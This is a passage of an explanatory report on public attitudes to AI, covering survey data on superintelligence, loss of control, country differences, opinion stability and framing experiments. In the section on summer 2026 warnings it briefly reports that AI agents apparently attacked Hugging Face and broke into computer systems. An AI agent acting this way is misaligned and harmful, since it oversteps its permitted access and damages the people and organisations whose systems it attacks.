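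Some low scorers may not have paid attention to the survey. Low scorers were less likely than high scorers to accept the reasons against superhuman AI, and also less likely to accept most of the reasons for advanced AI. Only 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Ignorance of AI seems unlikely to make anyone less keen on curing diseases, but people who click through a survey without reading it would get low scores and give lukewarm answers to everything.

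Careless answers may also have inflated support for AI among self-declared experts, some of whom probably ticked "support" whatever the question. Of the respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least 4% supported both.

The survey suggests that people who consider themselves experts on AI are more comfortable with superhuman AI, while people who can accurately describe today's AI are less comfortable with it. It can't show that teaching people about AI would frighten them.

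### Using AI

People who use AI a lot are more positive about its effect on the country, but not about everything it might do. The Annenberg centre divided its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month, and the table shows how many in each group expected a negative impact over ten years.

| Expected impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
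| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

People who use AI worry about jobs and privacy as much as people who don't. Someone who has learned a language with a chatbot's help knows from experience that AI can teach, but that gives her no reason to worry less about language teachers' jobs or about what the company does with her conversations.

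Worry is also common among the people who use AI most. Rutgers found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. In the Annenberg centre's spring survey, about 42% of employed heavy users and about 46% of non-users feared for their jobs.

The differences in the table don't show that using AI makes people more hopeful. Hopeful people may be readier to try it, and people who think it is ruining education may avoid it. People can also stop using AI because they come to dislike it. The centre interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer 2026, and the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If disappointed users became non-users, the non-users as a group would have become more negative even if nobody's opinion changed that summer. The share of non-users who expected AI to have a negative impact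 on the country rose from 46% to 54%, but with about 200 people in the group, an 8-point change could be due to chance.

### Experts and the public

AI experts are far more positive about AI than the public, with some exceptions. McClain and colleagues asked both groups the same questions in 2024.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be positive over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
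| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers, so they weren't more optimistic about everything. They may have known more about self-driving vehicles. The two groups differed little on regulation, since 56% of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much.

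The researchers found their experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. People who expect a technology to do harm are less likely to make a career of it, and having such a career gives them an interest in its success. Where experts work seems to matter too. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Employees may come to trust their industry, or people who distrust it may stay at universities, but a large difference in knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain the gap. The answers also predate the public warnings about superhuman AI that leading companies gave in 2026.

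A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. Participants rated short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI considering humans a threat, by how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad overall. Experts generally thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

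Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgement than other people did. An expert and a layperson could therefore agree on how risky and how useful a system would be, and still disagree about whether it would be a good thing. If so, giving the public the experts' information would narrow the gap but not close it.

Experts and the public gave similar ratings to AI making medical diagnoses and to criminals using AI, but differed more on AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. These comparisons of single scenarios are less reliable than the overall pattern because each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios. On average, about 25 experts (119 × 15 / 71) and about 235 members of the public rated each scenario.

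## How do attitudes differ between countries?

People in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia tend to be more worried about AI than people in much of Asia and Africa. Most international surveys ask about AI in general, though, and the few that ask about extinction or loss of control cover mainly Western countries.

### Eight countries in 2019

In July 2019, Google and the polling company Ipsos asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the written answers into the four themes in its title. "Futuristic" covers any mention of robots, science fiction or the future, whether or not the person liked the idea. An answer could fit several themes or none.

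| Country | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic | AI will be mostly good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 17% | 9% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Canada | 14% | 9% | 33% | 21% | 20% |
| United States | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% | 21% |
| France | 10% | 11% | 31% | 20% | 18% |
| South Korea | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% | 23% |
| Brazil | 23% | 14% | 21% | 34% | 38% |
| India | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% | 51% |
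| Nigeria | 25% | 11% | 11% | 19% | 37% |

The last column comes from a separate question for people who had heard of AI.

Leaving aside "futuristic", which can be good or bad, the most common theme was worry in Australia, Canada, the United States and France; excitement in Brazil, India and Nigeria; and usefulness in South Korea. South Koreans often mentioned voice assistants and automated homes, and few expressed worry, although AlphaGo had shocked the country only three years earlier.

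South Koreans did worry about AI's effect on personal relationships. When Kelley and colleagues asked about this, 61% of them expected AI to weaken relationships, compared with 34% to 50% of people in the other countries. People's first thoughts about AI are evidently a poor guide to what they fear when asked about a particular danger.

Over a third of all answers fit none of the themes; the share was 42% in the United States and 41% in Nigeria. The two countries still differ when these answers are excluded. About 52% of the remaining American answers (30 of 58) expressed worry, compared with about 19% of the Nigerian ones (11 of 59).

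The samples are a bigger problem. Ipsos recruited respondents from online panels, which resemble the general population fairly well in rich countries but over-represent city dwellers in poorer ones. Indian respondents were 30 years old on average and 70% were men, while American respondents were 44 on average and about half were men. Kelley and colleagues also warn that members of Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will make a good impression. The survey is reasonable for comparing Canada with South Korea, but much less reliable for comparing India as a whole with either.

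### Concern and excitement in 2025

The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. (The median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are lined up in order, so the three numbers needn't add up to 100%.)

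*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea, the smallest share of any country. South Korea also had one of the largest shares of people who were mainly excited, at 22%, according to the website Gondola. That tied it with Sweden for second place, behind Israel at 29% and just ahead of Nigeria at 20%. But most South Koreans, about 62%, must have felt both equally or given no answer. In 2019, 60% of them told Ipsos that AI could turn out good or bad for society depending on what happens, so they seem to have been undecided for years.

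Brazil's position changed more, from one of the three hopeful countries in 2019 to one of the most concerned by 2025. Brazilians may have become more negative about AI, as young Americans have. But Pew found that people who rarely use the internet are especially likely to be concerned, and an online panel misses most of them, so some of the apparent change could come from Pew reaching Brazilians whom Ipsos hadn't.

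In 2026, Public First, which polls for Politico, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on several large surveys from more than 30 countries. Majorities in most of those countries thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, although nervousness was growing. Southeast Asians were the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expected less from AI.

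### English-speaking countries and Western Europe

Attitudes also differ among rich Western countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, though majorities in most of the nine countries expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, which also discusses a nine-country survey, reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Many Europeans were undecided.

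In Britain, undecided people seem to be turning negative. The Office for National Statistics has repeatedly asked British adults whether AI will benefit them. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 27%, and the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. The share who agreed barely changed, from 38% to 36%. Individuals could have changed their views in any direction between surveys, but the simplest explanation is that undecided people became pessimistic while optimists kept their views. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* also found in April 2026 that many people still had no firm view.

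The Politico poll of September 2026 included more direct questions about the dangers of advanced AI. The full poll covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, just over two thousand in each country.

In the poll, 50.8% of respondents in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany wanted to pause AI development. The Russian site 72news.ru, relying on the news agency TASS, gives these figures but wrongly presents them as the shares who see a risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze reports 48% support for a pause in the United States, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says support was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%.

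More people saw a danger than wanted a pause. In each country, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The share was close to two thirds in the United States, Canada, Britain and France, so Germans and Spaniards must have been somewhat less worried.

Americans stand out for choosing the most extreme answer, with 17% thinking AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* puts the average across the six countries at 12%, so the average for the other five was about 11% ((6 × 12 − 17) / 5).

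The countries differ only slightly on a pause. Each country's result has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the margin for a difference between two countries is at least 3.1 points. The gap between Britain and Germany is larger than that, but the United States could be level with either France or Germany.

In Spain, 39.8% of people wanted development to continue, the highest share in the six countries. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany, at 45.1%, so at least that share of Spaniards must have backed one. That leaves at most 15% of Spaniards without an opinion, compared with 22% of Americans. This difference doesn't fully explain Spain's greater support for continuing, because among people with an opinion, 61% of Americans wanted a pause and at most about 56% of Spaniards did.

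Public First also asked whether people would accept falling behind other countries on AI for the sake of safety. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that majorities in Canada and Britain would, including 53% of Britons. This may be easier to accept in Canada and Britain, which are not ahead of the United States in AI, than in the United States, which would be giving up first place. Caution was also less divided by party in Europe and Canada than in the United States.

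### Losing control in Russia and the Czech Republic

In a national online poll in early November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified and 31% exaggerated, while 10% couldn't say.

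The newspaper reports that over 60% called them justified, but the figures of 18% and 41% add up to 59%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because two numbers that round to 18 and 41 always add up to less than 60. The error is small, but it changes "almost three in five" to "more than three in five".

Older Russians were more likely to think the fears were justified.

| Age | Justified |
|---|---|
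| 18–29 | 49% |
| 30–44 | 55% |
| 45–59 | 62% |
| 60 and over | 68% |

The Russian result looks like the opposite of the American pattern. Americans under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society in 2026, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. But older Americans were more opposed to superhuman AI than younger ones in 2025, which is much closer to the Russian result. Pollsters would have to ask both Russians and Americans about both jobs and control to show whether they really differ.

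Pew's results also suggest that Russia is fairly typical. In the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, older adults were generally more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. Young Americans have since caught up with older Americans, so the United States may be the unusual case.

In the Czech Republic, the research agency STEM/MARK gave 512 adults a choice of futures, which Aktuálně.cz reports.

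| Expected future | Share |
|---|---|
| AI escapes human control and acts against people | 31% |
| AI stays under human control | 21% |
| People severely limit or stop its development | 15% |
| AI escapes human control but benefits humanity | 12% |
| Nothing fundamental changes | 7% |
| No clear view | 14% |

Forty-three percent of Czechs expected one of the two futures in which people lose control of AI, twice as many as expected people to keep control. Over a quarter of that 43% thought things would turn out well anyway. Most polls can't identify this group because they count losing control as a harm by definition.

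Czechs had to pick the future they expected, while Russians only had to judge whether a fear was reasonable. The higher figure in Russia (59%, compared with 31% in the Czech Republic) therefore doesn't show that Russians are more afraid.

Fear of AI doesn't stop most Czech sceptics from using it. STEM/MARK found that 74% of them used AI, compared with 87% of optimists. A sceptic who stopped using a chatbot to translate letters would lose the convenience without noticeably reducing the risk of a machine takeover. The share among all Czech sceptics may be lower than 74%, because STEM/MARK surveyed people online.

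### Fears about particular jobs

Attitudes toward AI may depend less on a country's general mood than on what its people expect from a doctor or a judge. Dong, Conway and colleagues tested this idea in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), which covers AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

Their model starts with the individual. People have an idea of which traits a role requires, such as fairness or warmth, and of how far AI could ever show those traits. The model predicts that the further they think AI falls short of a role's requirements, the more they will fear it in that role. Suppose a woman thinks that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a judge needs 90 for fairness and AI could reach 50, a mismatch of 40 points. If she thinks a journalist needs only 60, the mismatch is 10, and the model predicts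 she will fear an AI journalist less than an AI judge, although she rates AI's fairness the same in both cases.

The same reasoning applies to differences between countries. People in two countries may agree that AI has no warmth, but if only one country's people expect warmth from doctors, the model predicts more fear of AI doctors there. People in two countries can also be equally afraid for different reasons, for example because those in one expect a lot of judges and those in the other have a low opinion of machines. Improving an AI system's manner with patients might therefore reassure people in one country but not in another.

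The model is more useful than explanations based on national character because it makes a testable prediction about which roles people in each country will fear most. But it rests on a correlation. Someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI judge may rate it as less fair for that reason, in which case the dislike would cause the mismatch rather than result from it.

Dong and colleagues' model also seems less suited to superintelligence. In the model, people fear AI because it lacks something the role needs, so a more capable machine should frighten them less. But people who fear losing control are often afraid because the machine would be too capable. The model could still cover part of that fear if people think a superintelligent machine would lack compassion or honesty. Even then, the size of the mismatch doesn't reflect how the machine's greater ability makes the missing trait more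 dangerous.

### Income, trust, culture and exposure

The 2019 survey seems to show that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI. In Nigeria, 78% expected AI to improve healthcare, compared with 56% of the whole sample. People in poorer countries may have more to gain from AI, since a machine that can diagnose malaria is more useful where doctors are scarce.

Although people in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI, the reverse is often true within countries. Czech optimists more often had high household incomes, and Pew found more concern among people with less education. So either something other than income makes people in rich countries more pessimistic, or the samples from poorer countries include too many younger and better-connected people. South Korea and Brazil don't fit the income explanation either. South Korea is rich but had the least concern in Pew's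 survey, while Brazil is much poorer but had about as much concern as the United States.

Trust in government fits the results better. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks, who were among the most concerned about AI. People who were excited about AI were more likely to trust their government to regulate it. Stanford HAI likewise describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

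This trust may have little to do with AI. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, so if both Indian figures describe all adults, at least 75% (89 − 14) trusted the government to regulate something they hadn't heard much about. They were presumably judging the government in general. Trusting the government could still make them calmer about AI, since people who think the authorities are competent have less reason to worry about any new technology. But being calm about AI could also make them more likely to trust the government to regulate it, because someone who sees little danger in AI doesn't need to trust a regulator very much to be satisfied with one.

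Cultural explanations are harder to test, because "culture" can cover any difference that remains unexplained. A common one is that English-language films and news teach people to fear machines. That would explain YouGov's results, but not why Italy matched the United States for concern in Pew's survey, or why the French were as worried as Australians in 2019. Nigerians, many of whom presumably knew the same films, answered the 2019 survey in English and expressed about a third as much worry as Americans.

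Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, thinks people fear AI because they lack experience with it. In every country in the Politico poll except Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI. Chilson said their experience would catch up with their fear. Spain's results support his view, since it had the fewest people who rarely used AI and the most who wanted development to continue. South Korea may also fit, as Kelley and colleagues linked its practical view of AI to its many robots and smart buildings.

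But fear should then decline as people get used to AI, whereas in Britain pessimism about its benefits nearly doubled in the years when chatbots became common. The Czech figures also imply that the AI users among the sceptics and optimists were split roughly evenly between the two groups, so even a country where everyone used AI could remain deeply divided about it. People probably learn from experience that a tool is useful, but they can't learn from it that the tool's successors will stay under control.

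### Languages, panels and governments

Some differences between countries may come from how pollsters translate their questions. For the 2019 survey, Kelley and colleagues hired linguists who removed English expressions that would be hard to translate, and wrote guidelines for each language so that a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" kept its meaning. Few pollsters describe taking this much care. Without it, a translation with a slightly stronger word for "concerned" could make a country look more frightened.

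Poll results can also change in translation. To Pontiki, a Greek newspaper, correctly says that relative majorities in the six countries wanted a pause, meaning that more people wanted one than wanted to continue. Digi24 instead reports that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, although only 47.7% of Americans and 45.1% of Germans did.

Online samples remain common. Ipsos (2026) again used online interviews in autumn 2025, when it surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google, including about a thousand each in Ireland and India. The Indian sample probably leans towards city dwellers again.

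Under an authoritarian government, people may also give whatever answer seems safe. In Russia, where the state prosecutes people for criticising the war in Ukraine, some will be wary of any stranger's questions. Whether AI might escape human control is a fairly harmless topic, because calling the fear justified doesn't accuse any official of anything, so the poll's 59% may reflect reasonably honest answers. Russians would take a much greater risk in saying truthfully whether they trust their government to regulate AI. The percentage alone wouldn't show whether high trust in such a country reflected real confidence or caution towards the pollster.

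## How firm are these opinions, and what changes them?

Comparing groups and countries makes sense only if people had opinions about AI before a pollster contacted them. Many may have had no opinion about superintelligence, since ordinary life doesn't require one. They could still answer survey questions by reacting to the wording or choosing whatever sounded sensible. If most respondents did this, the 2025 finding that 64% of Americans didn't support building superhuman AI would reflect the questionnaire more than public opinion.

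Large changes in results after small changes in wording would suggest such made-up answers, or non-attitudes, as would the same person giving different answers on different days.

### A more neutral question about a pause

In spring 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI development. Depending on the wording, 58% to 61% supported it and 19% to 23% opposed it. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question, reworded to keep people from giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders.

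It estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The estimates are based on responses from 2,444 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and were adjusted to match the population.

Including an opposing view probably didn't cause the drop in support, because YouGov did so in one of its three versions and still found 60% in favour and 21% against. The word "some" or the different sample may have mattered more. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one, so the majority doesn't depend on one persuasive wording. But that support could be shallow, because caution appeals to people who have never considered the subject, however neutrally a pollster describes it.

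Rethink Priorities warned that the subject was complicated and probably new to most respondents, and that surveys might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". It had begun a separate qualitative study of how people think about these questions.

Another result from the same poll shows why the warning was reasonable. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. A few months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found 9% and 41%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. It also offered fewer answers, so people who leaned slightly one way may have said that good and harm would be equal. That could explain why 46% chose "equal" in Monmouth's poll and only 19% did in Rethink Priorities' poll, but not why Monmouth also found more people expecting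 more harm than good. If people's opinions were firm, a different description of AI shouldn't change the results this much.

However, people who expected more harm, worried more or thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause. This suggests that people have at least a general attitude to AI, favourable or unfavourable, which they apply to whatever a pollster asks. That attitude is much less specific than an opinion about superintelligence.

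Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their views, since they might fear seeming unhinged for expecting AI to kill everyone, or naive for dismissing the idea. It asked respondents to estimate what share of the population considered extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said so themselves. Some respondents may have attributed their own unspoken fear to others, or they may just have guessed badly.

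### Asking the same people twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center provides a more direct test of non-attitudes, because 1,241 people answered its questions in both spring and summer 2026. The centre calculated the correlation between people's spring and summer answers, where 1 means that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others.

| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often respondents used AI | 0.66 |
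| AI's expected impact on the United States | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| New data centres in their area | 0.55 |

People's expectations about AI's impact were almost as stable as their reports of how often they used it. How often someone uses AI is a fact that most people wouldn't make up, so this is fairly good evidence that most people have some lasting view of AI.

Even with a correlation of 0.64, many respondents could have no real opinion. If some people gave the same answer both times and the rest answered at random, with the same overall spread of answers, the correlation would equal the first group's share of respondents. The other 36% would have been answering at random. Alternatively, everyone might have a real but vague opinion, and choose "somewhat negative" one month and "equal" the next. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

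It also leaves out some of the people most likely to have no opinion. The calculation for AI's impact includes only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the other 12% said "not sure" or gave no answer at least once. Many people admit that they don't know when a subject is unfamiliar. In the spring survey, 33% weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, and 30% weren't sure how AI would affect competition with China.

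The centre's questions were about AI in general, which most people have at least heard of. Views on superintelligence may well be less stable. Testing this would require asking the same people about superintelligence twice.

### Does humanlike language make AI more frightening?

If opinions about AI are not firm, the way people write about it might shape them. Critics often argue that anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people (as in a chatbot "thinks" or "decides"), exaggerates what AI can do and feeds fears about jobs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' views.

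Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and randomly gave each one a packet of seven or eight pages to read. Each packet contained excerpts from three articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. There were two versions of each packet, with the same content but different wording. For example, some people read that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 718 readers across these four versions.

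Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions about loss of control measured agreement with statements such as that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The questions about replacement covered whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether participants would prefer AI to human doctors and teachers, and whether AI would replace human experts and human interaction. The researchers compared how much answers changed among readers of each version.

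Hou and colleagues assessed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on views about loss of control and on the overall measure of replacement. The only unclear result concerned how capable AI would be compared with human teachers.

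For language models alone, the evidence on replacement again favoured little or no effect, but the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive. The second result matters most for fear of superintelligence, since few people worry about losing control of systems that recommend films. The experiment also can't show what effect years of reading about machines that "want" things might have.

### What a frightening text can change

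Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Their overall views on replacement don't seem to have changed, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive.

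The change in views about society is more convincing than the change in confidence about safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading, but different questions about safety testing. If the later safety questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions of the other packets, because both groups answered the same sets of questions. For the Doomsday packet, the researchers looked only at how readers' own answers changed, so that result has no such comparison.

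The result for society shows that opinions can shift within an hour, at least among people who read carefully for pay and then answer immediately. It doesn't show that the shift lasts until the next day.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that if people think about machines destroying humanity, they will pay less attention to harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

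One group of participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious each would be.

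Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms.

Only the second experiment produced a result that supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance, so the second experiment's result was probably a fluke.

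In the third experiment, all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, including the group that had just read about extinction. Reading a few headlines evidently adds to people's fears without changing which harms they think are more likely.

These ratings don't settle the whole dispute. People can rate two risks as high at the same time, but a newspaper has one front page and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Even if voters cared about biased software as much as before, a minister could neglect it because of extinction warnings.

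Campaigners complain that extinction warnings don't get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out what persuades people, but also to favour their own approach.

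Their conclusion is consistent with Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, in which everyday worry about AI was more closely related to expecting general harm than to expecting extinction. Someone who fears losing her job can picture her manager telling her, and she can do something about the risk, such as retraining.

### Repeated questions since 2021

Several pollsters have put the same question to Americans more than once. The table shows how many gave the negative answer each time.

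| Pollster and answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | 44% | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the country | – | – | – | 42% (spring), 39% (summer) |

The largest change in Pew's series came before the years in the table. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 37% were more concerned than excited in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the following summer, the figure was 52%. The 2021 question described AI slightly differently, but the wording can't explain the later jump. Most of the 14-point rise came from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell by 10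 points.

Since then the national figure has hardly moved, although AI systems have become far more capable. People's first encounter with chatbots seems to have affected opinion more than later improvements did. After 2024, young adults became more concerned and people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned, but these changes cancel out in the national figure.

Gallup found that hostility toward AI fell after 2023, then returned to its 2023 level in 2026, so a comparison with 2025 alone makes the change look like a new surge. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell in 2026, from 31% to 27%, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Expectations about jobs, however, are the most pessimistic in the series, with 79% expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, compared with 75% in 2023.

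Pew's figures may have changed differently because they measure feelings. Someone who found chatbots useful in 2025 could have stopped calling them harmful and still felt uneasy.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found the steepest recent change, with the share expecting more harm than good rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share without an opinion fell 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell 4, so much of the rise probably came from people who had been undecided.

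### What the warnings of summer 2026 moved

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More reports of agents breaking into computer systems followed, and in September industry figures, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Such news might turn the public against AI.

Most of the repeated polls came too early to show whether OpenAI's finding changed opinions. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center finished on 19 July, a day before the finding, so the sharp rise in opposition to local data centres between Annenberg's two surveys can't be a reaction to it. Opposition rose by about as much among people who took part in both surveys, which shows that people changed their minds. Opinion on AI can clearly move fast, but in this case it moved on a concrete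 local question.

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the incidents. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the September poll, which Quinnipiac introduced by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% did, a result it calls little changed. If both polls had the 3.3-point margin of error reported for March, the margin for the difference is about 4.7 points. The true change was then probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a large rise in pessimism is unlikely.

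But the question is about people's "day-to-day lives", and an attack on a technology company's servers doesn't affect most people's daily lives. Someone could have become much more afraid of losing control of AI in August and still have given the same answer, because the chatbot she uses for recipes worked as well as before. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September but not in March. In March, 80% were concerned about AI in general, but that question is too different to serve as a baseline. So the polls don't show whether the incidents increased fear of extinction or loss of control.

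The incidents also probably didn't start the rise in fear for jobs. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. The article appeared on 15 September, in the middle of the warnings, but Quinnipiac had already found a similar rise by March, long before the incidents.

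A few pages about catastrophe shifted people's views in an experiment, while months of alarming news left Quinnipiac's figure unchanged. This may be because the experiment's participants read every page and answered minutes later, while most people see a headline or two between other news. By September, many of those inclined to think badly of AI also already did. The news may have moved groups in opposite directions, or it may have made pessimists more afraid without creating new ones, a change that a question with two answers can't measure.

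### AI among voters' other concerns

People can hold an opinion firmly but rarely think about it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. When people chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% picked AI, fewer than picked nuclear war (42%), climate change, asteroids or pandemics. Around the same time, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, so most of that concern was probably not a daily worry.

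Those figures predate three years of news about AI, and the issue surely matters more to people now. Over a third of respondents in the 15-country poll ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, but that concern won't necessarily influence their vote this year.

Other issues came first for voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Just before the vote, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. When exit pollsters asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Among people who voted Republican, immigration came second.

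AI did matter to voters in the form of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, compared with about nine in ten for the cost of living and about as many for government corruption. Because voters could call any number of issues major, these answers don't show that they would change their vote over data centres.

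### Whether AI changed votes

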